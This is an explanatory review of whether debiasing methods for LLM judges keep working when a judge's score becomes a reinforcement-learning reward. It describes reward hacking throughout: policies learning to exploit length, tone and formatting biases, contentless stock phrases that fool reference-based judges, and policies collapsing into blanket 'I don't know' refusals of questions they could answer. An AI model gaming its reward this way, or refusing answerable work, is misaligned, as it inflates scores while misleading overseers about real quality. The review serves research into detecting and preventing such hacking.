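# Do debiasing methods for LLM judges keep working when the judge's score is a reinforcement learning reward?

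## What is a debiased LLM judge, and what changes when its score becomes a reward?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade text, usually another language model's answers. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, are poor measures of the quality of open-ended answers. LLM judges now grade answers on public benchmarks such as AlpacaEval. They also supply the reward in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model generates answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well.

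LLM judges have systematic biases, and researchers have developed several methods for reducing them. They tested most of these methods on fixed sets of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, keeps producing new answers, and each update moves it towards answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A debiasing method that works on a fixed set of answers may not keep working under these conditions.

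### Judges and their biases

A judge can score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10, or compare two answers and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer. A judge that scores single answers gives that number directly. With a judge that compares answers, developers can match each answer against a fixed baseline, or against other answers to the same prompt, and use the share of comparisons it wins.

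Neither ranking answers in pairs nor scoring them singly is always more accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested both on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer. GPT-4o reached 90.5% accuracy when it ranked pairs and 88.0% when it scored answers singly. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better scoring answers singly, with 79.3% accuracy compared with at best 76.8% in pairs. They also found that averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, usually works better than taking the single most likely score.

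*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal judgment as a function of Q alone, where Q is how well each answer does the task. Real judgments also depend on Z, features of the answer that are irrelevant to the task, and on C, the context in which the judge sees it. A judge is biased when a change in Z or C changes its verdict while Q stays the same. An error with another cause, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36 because the judge missed the arithmetic, is not bias.

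Their list has twelve biases. Two of them, position and length, recur throughout the literature on judges, as do style and self-preference:

- Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular slot, whatever it contains.
- Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers that are no better.
- Style bias is a preference for a certain presentation, such as headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content.
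- Self-preference is a preference for answers from the judge's own model or model family.

A policy controls the style of its answers but does not normally choose the position in which they appear.

### Five methods, aimed at different errors

Order swapping targets position bias. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts agree, the verdict stands. If they disagree, the usual rule is to record a tie or average the two scores.

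Reference answers help when the judge may not know the correct answer. The judge sees an answer known or assumed to be good beside the one it is grading, so it can compare the two instead of solving the problem itself. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites earlier work by Zheng and colleagues in which references reduced judge failures, particularly on mathematics and reasoning questions.

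A rubric replaces one overall impression with a list of weighted criteria specific to the prompt, which the judge checks one by one. This is meant to remove vagueness, since two readings of "overall quality" can weigh accuracy and completeness differently. Rubrics also introduce errors. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the judge's verdict on one criterion shifts depending on the other criteria in its prompt, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) lists distortions from the order of the criteria and the labels on the scores.

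Calibration corrects a judge's scores after the judge produces them, without changing the judge itself. It uses a sample of human labels to adjust the scores so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, or are the ones people prefer. This removes overconfidence, and calibrating within groups of comparisons can also remove biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), for example, treats length bias as overconfidence within the group of comparisons where one answer is longer, and corrects many such groups at once.

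Panels of judges are meant to cancel the biases of any single model, such as self-preference. Several models grade the same answer, and the panel combines their verdicts by taking the mean, going with the majority or requiring unanimity. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating experiments, averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% for sentence toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

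A judge is called debiased if it has one or more of these corrections, even if some bias remains.

### How well debiasing works on fixed answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies on the same material with five judge models. Short codes identify the strategies:

| Code | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| B0 | Gives a verdict with reasons after a minimal prompt (the baseline) |
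| S1 | Order swapping, with a tie if the two verdicts disagree |
| S2 | Answers three times at different levels of randomness; the majority wins |
| S3 | Votes in a panel of models from different families |
| S4 | Scores five general criteria from 1 to 5, then gives a verdict |
| S5 | Analyses the answers step by step before the verdict (chain of thought) |
| S6 | Grades with a reference answer |
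| S7 | Uses the full combination of strategies |
| S8 | Order swapping with one prompt that merges S4 and S5 |

The main statistical tests compare S1, S4, S5 and S8 with the baseline, so the study provides far more evidence about swapping, general criteria and step-by-step reasoning than about panels or references. The runs date from April to June 2025, and newer models have since succeeded all five judges.

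To measure bias, Soumik built pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one side minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always picks the same kind of answer. Style bias, here a preference for markdown formatting over plain prose with the same content, ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Position bias was at most 0.04. To check whether markdown is just easier to read, two people (one of them Soumik) compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is wide.

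The paper measured agreement with people on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat questions with human preference labels. Of twenty combinations of model and strategy, five showed a statistically significant gain in agreement: S8 with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B, S5 with Claude, and S1 with Flash. The paper reports both three and two as the number of gains that remain significant after correcting for the twenty tests. This discrepancy matches its two methods of analysis, since three gains remain significant with the p-values from its regression and two with those from its simpler paired test.

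The table shows those gains alongside two other measurements from Soumik. "Padding bias" is the judge's preference for answers lengthened with filler, measured on 50 pairs. LLMBar is a benchmark of adversarial pairs in which the worse answer has superficially appealing features.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, B0 → S8 | Padding bias, B0 → S8 | LLMBar accuracy, B0 → S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | +0.40 → +0.32 | 83.5% → 76.0% |
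| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | −0.12 → +0.14 | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | −0.04 → +0.28 | 73.4% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | +0.44 → +0.56 | 66.5% → 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | +0.24 → +0.36 | 80.0% → 78.5% |

The middle column deserves more attention than the paper gives it. S8 is the best strategy by agreement with people, but under it four of the five judges leaned further towards padded answers than before. S8 also did little to reduce style bias, which went from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.74 for Gemini Pro. Each figure is noisy because there were only fifty pairs per judge, but a judge can evidently agree with people more often on average while keeping, or even strengthening, a preference that a policy could exploit.

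On LLMBar, order swapping (S1) significantly lowered the accuracy of three judges (Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama), partly because of how answers are scored. S1 declares a tie when its two calls disagree, and a tie always counts as an error because every LLMBar pair has a better answer. S1 therefore needs both calls to be right, while the baseline needs only one correct call, so S1 can't beat the baseline except by random variation. Declaring ties helps on MT-Bench, where human graders declared a tie in 97 of the 400 comparisons and most of the judges hardly ever do when asked only once.

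Soumik measured the low figure for position bias on pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the easy verdict. When the answers differ, their order still matters for some judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order, and in 87% of them the judge chose whichever summary came second. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the estimated effect was close to zero.

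Newer judges can also correct themselves to some extent. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had judges give a verdict, check it for signs of a named bias, and then decide again. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven kinds of bias. Results improved in 20 of the 21 combinations, all except gpt-oss-120b on position bias. The largest improvement was for Gemma on length bias, from 76.4% to 91.6%.

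Authority bias, which here means being swayed by fabricated citations, caused the most trouble. Claude initially got 106 of 500 such cases wrong. Self-critique corrected 28 of them, while a plain warning in the original prompt corrected 62. The critique typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased.

Calibration also reduces bias under these conditions. Across five datasets, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* reports median reductions of about 64% in position bias, 60% in length bias and 46% in family bias, with accuracy up by about 4.6 points on average. The method's guarantees may not extend to kinds of answers missing from the calibration data. This is a minor limitation for a fixed benchmark, but it matters more in training because the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers.

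### From score to reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to turn scores into training. The policy samples several answers to one prompt; each is a rollout. The training judge, the one whose score serves as the reward, grades them all. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

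Suppose four rollouts receive made-up scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Suppose also that the last answer is wrong and got its score because of its confident tone. An accurate judge would have given it 0.2. The mean would then be 0.3, the standard deviation 0.1, and the advantages −1, +1, +1 and −1. The judge's error on one answer therefore reinforces that answer and also penalizes the two best answers in the group.

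If a judge overrates every rollout in a group by the same amount, the group's mean score rises by that amount and the advantages don't change. Only errors that differ between rollouts in the same group can affect the policy.

A judge's score for an answer can be treated as the answer's true quality plus an error. A fixed test measures the average size of that error over answers already collected. Training raises the average score over answers the policy itself writes, and it can do this by increasing either the quality or the error. In effect, it searches for answers whose errors inflate the score most. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises this way while true quality stays flat or falls. Zhou and colleagues identify biased judges as one way it can happen, and later sections discuss training runs that test this.

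A judge that is accurate on a test can still fail as a reward. Suppose a judge grades 98% of 1,000 test answers correctly, and its only errors are accepting wrong answers that end with a paragraph claiming to have checked the result. Now suppose its score is used to train a policy on prompts the policy cannot yet solve, and 2% of the rollouts end in such a paragraph. In groups of four, about 8% of the groups contain at least one of these rollouts (1 − 0.98⁴). A group with exactly one has rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the bad answer an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If each update multiplied the odds of the closing paragraph by 1.5, an invented but unremarkable figure, its share would pass 50% after ten updates and 98% after twenty. The same judge would then be wrong about nearly every answer it graded, and the average reward would be close to 1 even though the policy still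 could not solve any of the prompts.

A good judge with a reference answer can realistically reach 98% accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten recent models 600 hard questions, each with the correct answer and a candidate answer to classify. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and the best set-up reached 98.3%. Part of the answer key came from the judges' consensus, however, which may inflate these figures.

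The direction of the errors varied far more than their number. On the 124 questions where the judges almost all agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 only by rejecting correct ones. When the score is a reward, rejecting some correct answers wastes training signal and may push the policy away from a good way of writing, but it doesn't reward wrong answers. False acceptances do reward wrong answers, and a policy can learn to exploit them. More detailed instructions reduced the share of errors that were false acceptances from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, with little loss of accuracy.

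A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers also may not show how easily surface features change its verdicts. Zhou and colleagues compared two reward models, networks trained to output a score, that were both about 83% accurate on unaltered pairs. When the researchers added irrelevant features such as flattery or a citation, one model changed 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other changed 23.3%.

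## Which judge biases can a policy act on, and does order swapping survive?

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's bias only if something in its own answers triggers that bias. Splitting the judge's score into four parts shows why:

score = Q + B(answer) + C(presentation) + noise

Q is the answer's true quality, and B is the error caused by irrelevant features of the answer. C is the context term from Zhou and colleagues, which covers anything outside the answer, such as the slot it appears in. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write the score as the same sum without C.

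Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights in the direction given by the average, over sampled answers, of

score × ∇ log π(answer)

Here π(answer) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and ∇ log π(answer) is the direction to move the weights to raise it. ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's answers because probabilities sum to 1, so the policy cannot make every answer more likely at once. Any part of the score that is independent of the answer therefore drops out of the average, including C and the noise. Q and B remain because they vary with the answer, and the update contains nothing that separates them.

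This is true on average, but C and the noise still make individual updates more erratic. B matters only if the policy sometimes produces the feature the judge likes. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted one preference at a time in a judge, and the policy exploited it in six of eight settings. They suspect that in the other two, the favoured feature was too rare for the policy to discover.

### Sorting the biases

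B is bias that the policy can control, and C is bias that it cannot. The table sorts the twelve biases listed by Zhou and colleagues this way, and adds self-preference.

| Bias | Trigger | Can the policy supply the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Length, formatting, citations, confident tone, emotional tone, specific detail, flattery | The wording of the answer | Yes |
| Gender, race | Identity cues in the answer | Yes, unless the cues come from the prompt |
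| Position | The slot in which the answer appears | No, if the slot does not depend on the answer |
| Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer one of the answers | Only by writing such a claim into its own answer |
| Superficial reflection | A phrase like "wait, let me think" between two answers, which makes the second look like a correction | Only by opening its own answer with such a phrase |
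| Self-preference | Resemblance between the answer and the judge's own writing | Partly |

The judge's random seed and the choice of judge model also belong to C.

A policy can exploit only part of a judge's self-preference. The policy doesn't choose its judge, and all rollouts in a group come from the same model, so a bonus for belonging to the judge's family would cancel. But some rollouts will read more like the judge's own writing than others, and if the judge rewards that resemblance, the policy can move towards the judge's style during training. The size of this effect depends on the judge. Soumik found that judges comparing Gemini's answers with Claude's did not uniformly prefer their own family. The drift towards the judge's style, like the bandwagon and reflection routes in the table, is inferred from how the bias works, and none of the training runs discussed below isolates any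 of the three.

### Position bias against a fixed baseline

Suppose the judge compares every rollout for a prompt with the same baseline answer, and the rollout always comes first. If the first position adds a constant bonus to the score, every rollout receives it, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean, as any shared error would. The judge then needs to compare each pair in only one order.

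Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement in the training of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model. The judge compared each rollout with a fixed baseline answer, in the same order for every rollout of a prompt, so that position bias would cancel within the group. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead randomizes the order when collecting rewards. If the order varies within a group, two equally good rollouts can get different rewards because the judge favors one position. That difference averages out over many groups but adds noise to each one.

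A constant bonus is a simplification, since a probability of winning can't rise above 1. A more realistic model is

probability of winning = σ(q + d), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where q is how much better the rollout is than the baseline and d is the slot bias. Let d be +2 in the favoured slot and −2 in the other, and use the probability itself as the reward.

| Arrangement | Reward at q = 0 | Reward at q = 1 | Gap |
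|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| Favoured slot only | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.072 |
| Disfavoured slot only | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.150 |
| Both orders, averaged | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.111 |

The better answer ranks higher in every row. Averaging both orders also gives an answer identical to the baseline exactly 0.5, which Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) cite in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* as a reason for building their reward this way. But averaging restores less than half of the original gap between the two answers, because the slot bias pushes both calls away from the steep middle of the curve. Using only the disfavoured slot would separate these two answers more than averaging does, and using only the favoured slot would do the same for answers worse than the baseline.

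GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes differences of scale. With two rollouts at q = 0 and two at q = 1, the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1 in every row of the table. With more than two levels of quality, the spacing between them also matters, and division does not correct it. Yu (2026) points out in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* that GRPO's advantages stay the same only under changes that rescale a group's rewards or shift them all equally. With three rollouts at q = 0, 1 and 2, the middle one has an advantage of +0.17 without position bias, +0.33 in the favoured slot and −0.07 after averaging. The best and worst rollouts keep their signs in all three cases.

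Division doesn't restore precision either, because it enlarges the judge's random errors along with the gap. Suppose each call has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap between q = 0 and q = 1 is then 2.3 times the error without position bias, but only 0.7 times the error in the favoured slot. Averaging two calls with independent errors raises the ratio from 0.7 to 1.6, because the gap is wider and the error is smaller.

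The loss is larger if the judge returns only a binary win-or-lose verdict. From the favoured slot, a group with two rollouts at q = 0 and two at q = 1 would win all four comparisons 70% of the time, and GRPO would learn nothing from the identical rewards. Without position bias, all four verdicts would agree 15% of the time.

Flat regions of the curve can cause problems even when position bias isn't the reason. Reflection AI found that rewards taken from the judge's raw preference scores were near the maximum for answers barely better than the baseline, or no better at all. It switched to verdicts on a five-level scale. The reward also saturated when baseline answers were too easy to beat.

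Xu and colleagues argue that the same flatness limits reward hacking. When the policy already beats the baseline easily, further gains change the reward very little, so training puts less pressure on those prompts. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that does not standardize rewards within a group of rollouts. GRPO would undo much of this protection, because dividing by a small standard deviation turns small reward differences back into full-sized advantages.

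If the slot bias is very strong, the verdicts contain little information about quality for order swapping to restore. Soumik's judges showed almost no slot bias on identical answers, but smaller specialized judges can have much more. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* reports that reversing the order of the answers lowered the score of one judge model, RRM-7B, from 75.8% to 29.6% on an instruction-following benchmark. With d = 5 in the model above, the averaged gap between q = 0 and q = 1 is only 0.008. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image generation, warns that a judge whose accuracy collapses when the order changes gives a spurious reward tied to that order. Keeping the slot constant within a group stops the order from favouring one rollout over another, but it can't add information about quality that the verdicts lack.

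### Where the cancellation fails

The derivation so far assumes the slot bias is the same for every rollout. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), citing Shi and colleagues, reports that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. If so, the slot bias d depends on the answer, and putting every rollout in the same slot can reverse their ranking.

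Suppose d is 2 for a rollout that equals the baseline and 0.5 for a rollout with q = 1. In the favoured slot, the first scores 0.881 and the second 0.818, so the policy would learn to match the baseline rather than beat it. Averaging both orders gives 0.500 and 0.720, which ranks the better rollout higher. In this model, averaging always preserves the ranking if the bias is equal and opposite in the two slots and shrinks as the gap in quality widens. This is a good reason to make the second call even when a fixed baseline seems to make it unnecessary. However, this result is derived from the model, and the training runs below don't test it.

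The order of other material in the judge's prompt can also affect some answers more than others. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests this in rubric prompts by comparing how answers rank under a fixed order and under a balanced set of orders. The top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the lowest average bias, it changed on 21% to 38%. An effect that differs between answers doesn't cancel in the group mean. Under a fixed order it acts as part of B, and in principle a policy could learn to write answers that benefit from it. Swapping two answers would not remove the effect, because it comes from the order within the rubric.

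Recording a tie when the two verdicts disagree creates another problem, because a tie earns the rollout half the reward. A rollout somewhat worse than the baseline (q = −1) receives a split verdict 71% of the time when d = 2 and the two calls are independent. Its average reward is 0.389, compared with 0.269 from an unbiased judge.

GRPO can give a reward of 0.5 the same weight as a reward of 1. If one rollout in a group of four wins in only one order and the other three lose in both, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are +1.73 for the first rollout and −0.58 for the rest, the same as if the first had won in both orders. This does no harm if the first rollout really is the best of the four. But if it won its one verdict through a confident tone, training reinforces that tone as strongly as if it had won both. Counting a split verdict as a loss would prevent this, but it would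 also discard many small, real improvements.

Some methods compare rollouts with each other instead of with a baseline, including ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO, according to Yu's overview of related work. The two rollouts in a pair can't both get the same slot bonus, because one has to come second. Suppose four equally good rollouts are compared once in every pairing, and the lower-numbered rollout always appears first. With d = 2, the first rollout wins 88% of its comparisons and the fourth wins 12%. If these win rates are the rewards, GRPO assigns advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to answers of identical quality. Showing each pair in both orders gives every rollout a win rate of 50%.

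These errors average out over many groups if the numbering is unrelated to the content, but not if the training system numbers rollouts in the order they finish. Short answers finish sooner, so they would usually take the first slot, and position bias would become a length bias that the policy can act on. This failure is hypothetical, but it shows that the policy can influence position unless the trainer assigns slots independently of the answers.

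### Evidence from training runs

Yu comes closest to testing the claim about position bias directly, but the policies are small neural networks rather than language models. They are trained on control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, with comparisons between attempts as the only reward. Yu proves that position bias leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the order of presentation does not depend on the policy's actions. Strictly speaking, if the judge ignores the attempts in some share of comparisons, the signal about quality shrinks by that share but keeps the same direction.

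On the landing task, the average final score over ten runs was 262 with correct comparisons and 250 with simulated position bias. Flipping the same proportion of verdicts at random, about 25%, reduced it to 70. This contrast supports the proof, but it also shows the limits of an argument about averages. Training collapsed under random flips even though, by Yu's derivation, they only halve the expected update and don't change its direction.

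Results on a second task, Acrobot, were less clear. Yu's more robust variant also learns to predict comparisons from the starting situations. It failed in none of ten runs with correct comparisons, one with position bias, and two when the simulated judge chose the first attempt whenever it was unsure.

Yu also ran a small pilot with a real LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judge was right on only 53% of pairs where both attempts crashed and were almost equally bad, and such pairs dominated early training. The resulting policies landed in 27% of episodes, compared with 92% for policies trained on error-free comparisons made equally often. Errors confined to near-ties do not, in theory, change the direction of learning, but they can still leave a weak policy with very little to learn from.

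For language models the evidence is less direct. Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with rewards averaged over both orders, and it scored 52.3 overall on their internal tests, against 50.9 for a model trained with standard PPO. The two runs also differed in the reward model and in the use of a baseline answer, so the gain can't be credited to swapping. They do report how swapping affected the judge's accuracy on fixed pairs:

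| Test set | First order | Second order | Both, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of prompts | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% |
| RewardBench | 89.5% | 90.2% | 91.0% |

Averaging over both orders added about one point over the better single order on two of the sets and nothing on the third. These gains may be small because the researchers had already trained the judge on both orders and penalized it for inconsistent verdicts. A direct test would train the same policy twice with the same judge, once with each pair judged in one order and once with each pair judged in both. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Reflection AI reports that comparison for their pairwise rewards.

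Instead of swapping answers during policy training, developers can train the judge to be consistent. *J1* (2025) trains judges on both orders and rewards consistent verdicts. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), the judge initially favoured the later answer but moved towards an even split during its own reinforcement learning. Scoring each answer separately avoids order bias, but it often gives less detailed rewards. In Yu's tests of two LLM judges on landing attempts, separate scoring left 47% to 50% of pairs tied, and direct comparisons were 8 to 10 points more accurate. Reflection AI found that separate scores within each group of rollouts covered only about a quarter of the reward range.

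None of these remedies for position bias deals with B. In the sigmoid model, a rollout that is no better than the baseline but gains b = 1 from its tone scores 0.611 after averaging both orders. A truly better rollout, with q = 1 and no bonus from tone, gets the same score. The tone is present in both orders, so swapping cannot separate it from quality.

Reflection AI's experience training Beam fits this. Its judge preferred longer answers, so the developers subtracted a penalty for length. They also added two graders to catch common ways of gaming the reward. One penalized unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and self-validation, and the other penalized withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. In the first version of the recipe, performance on held-out comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The final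 version kept improving throughout training, and human raters preferred Beam to a competing model, GLM-5.2, in 56.3% of comparisons, almost exactly the 56.5% predicted by the in-house evaluation. The developers changed the judge, the baseline answers and the penalties between versions, so the effect of any one change is unclear. But the biases they had to repair were triggered by the answers, and order swapping gives no protection against such biases. It should remain effective against position bias as long as slots are independent of the answers.

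## Do reference answers protect the reward, or does the policy learn to imitate them?

A reference answer spares the judge from solving the problem itself, which reduces its errors on fixed answers. In training, the reference also becomes a target for the policy to imitate. The policy normally never sees the reference, so it can reproduce the text only by gradually memorizing it for prompts that recur. But references for different prompts often come from the same source and share a typical length, layout and phrasing, which the policy can learn from its rewards alone.

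How much imitation pays depends on how the reward uses the reference.

| Use of the reference | What earns reward | What copying only its surface gains |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence check | A short final answer that matches the reference | Nothing, if the judge really compares the two |
| Quality comparison | An open-ended answer as good as the reference, or better | Whatever bonus the judge gives to that style |
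| Closeness | Text that resembles the reference, or the usual output of the model that wrote it | Often a large part of the reward |

### Checking short answers

For mathematics and factual questions, the judge typically sees the question, the reference and the policy's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges often fail to make this comparison. In one of their training runs, Qwen2.5-72B supplied the reward and was given the reference answer. The policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were just stock phrases that introduced a solution without giving one. The judge kept accepting them, and training collapsed.

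The researchers then gave a range of judges ten replies with no content, including blanks, punctuation marks and stock phrases, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these replies, and those judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of grading ordinary answers against references.

| Judge | Contentless replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one set | VerifyBench accuracy |
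|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

The accuracy figures are almost the same, so they can't be used to predict which judge would fail. All of the general-purpose judges in the table now have successors, which may accept fewer such replies.

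Under GRPO, a contentless reply becomes more likely on average if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's real attempts. For example, if the judge accepts 67% of contentless replies and 40% of real attempts, the policy gets more reward from contentless replies. The highest acceptance rate for any contentless reply matters more than the average across them, because training shifts the policy towards whichever reply is accepted most often.

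To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues sampled 20,000 examples from a set of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, labelled these fragments as wrong, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the original set plus the fragments. None of the ten test replies was among the fragments. But much of the improvement came from ordinary training as a grader. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the contentless replies, and a version trained on only the original 160,000 examples accepted 1.1%. Adding the fragments reduced this to 0.1% and reduced the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

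The paper's main experiments test the repaired judge on this fixed list of replies, not against a policy that can search for new ones. They also don't test phrases at the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the result. The researchers suggest studying those in future work.

A simpler fix is to leave the question out of the judge's prompt. For Qwen2.5-72B, this reduced the average acceptance rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, which contains simpler arithmetic problems. This may work because the judge can do little except compare the reply with the reference. On more general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question to grade such answers. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the overall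 rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### References that help, and answer keys that don't

A judge given reference answers can also work well as a reward. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Saying "I don't know" earned half the reward of an accepted answer. They then asked each model for capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia's, that it could name before training.

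| Reward for Llama-3.1-8B | Score on new questions | Known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without references, default threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Same judge, strict threshold | 69.0 | 98% |
| Same judge shown the reference, default threshold | 85.9 | 0% |

A right answer scores 100 and "I don't know" scores 50. Without references, the judge at its default threshold accepted many wrong answers, so the policy never learned to abstain. With the strict threshold, the policy learned to abstain, but it also refused to name capitals it knew. A judge that had the reference could penalize wrong answers without rejecting a whole category of right ones. Qwen2.5-7B, the other trained model, refused to name 82% of the capitals it knew after training with the strict judge, and none after training with the judge that had references.

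These benefits depend on comparing answers with the reference flexibly. On NQ-open, a set of questions with short reference answers, Yue and Vance also graded answers by string matching. This rejected 37% to 39% of the right answers, compared with 4% to 13% on their other two question sets. Llama trained with this grading abstained on 70% of new questions and scored 59.8, down from 61.1 before training. Four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. When the researchers blocked that phrase, these four models were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the model before this training.

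The reward rule explains much of the refusal. If the policy is right with probability p and the key rejects 38% of right answers, answering gets an average reward of 0.62p. Abstaining gets 0.5, so answering is better only if p is above 0.81. With a perfect key, answering would be better whenever p is above 0.5.

Replacing the string match with a judge that was given the reference answers raised Llama's score on NQ-open from 59.8 to 65.1. However, one of the two Qwen runs with that judge also collapsed into constant refusal.

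When a problem has no reference answer, a judge can work out its own answer before grading. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a verifier that did this avoided the false acceptances that inflated a reference-free judge's scores in three of five runs.

### Comparing open-ended answers

An emotional conversation or an essay has no single correct answer, so the judge can only compare its quality with the reference's. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of comparison in *Echo-N1* while training a model for supportive conversation. They used WorldPM-72B, a reward model that scores each answer numerically, fine-tuned on their own preference data.

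One version used the raw score as the reward. After about 3,000 training samples, the reward rose sharply and the answers grew much longer, because the reward model had learned to score longer answers higher. The other version used the predicted probability that the answer beat a fixed, highly rated reference, and the same reward hacking began at about 4,000 samples. The reference did not prevent the hacking, and only repeated runs could confirm that it caused the delay.

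The reference may have offered so little protection because of how the probability of winning is computed. As in the earlier fixed-baseline example, models of this kind usually apply the sigmoid function to the difference between the two answers' scores. The reference's score is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so subtracting it and applying the sigmoid changes the spacing of the rollouts' rewards but not their order, and a long answer with an inflated score still ranks first. If WorldPM's probability has this usual form, comparing with a reference cannot correct its length bias.

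A judge that reads both answers together may also detect, for example, that the policy's answer ignores something the user said, while the reference responds to it. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge of this kind, which writes out its reasoning before choosing. Policy training with it stayed stable, without runaway growth in answer length. That run also rewarded the policy for sounding human, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reading the answers side by side.

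WorldPM had been the better judge on fixed pairs, with accuracy of 98.0% versus 93.3% on familiar data and 78.3% versus 69.0% on unfamiliar data. The second reward showed a similar reversal. A judge that saw only the reply caught 90.6% of a set of difficult machine-written examples, while one that also saw the conversation caught 31.3%. Yet the reply-only judge led to severe reward hacking, and the researchers considered only the one that saw the conversation usable in training.

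The reward for imitation also depends on how the judge treats ties. If every answer as good as the reference earns the full reward, a perfect imitation earns the maximum, and the policy can't gain more by improving on it. If only better answers earn a reward, a perfect imitation earns nothing, so the policy must produce answers the judge prefers to the reference. The judge could prefer them because they are better or because they exploit a bias.

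Zhang and colleagues trained their final model by rewarding only answers better than the reference. The references were Gemini 2.5 Pro answers rated 3 out of 5, so the policy had a realistic chance of beating them. The researchers also removed prompts on which the policy already beat the reference consistently.

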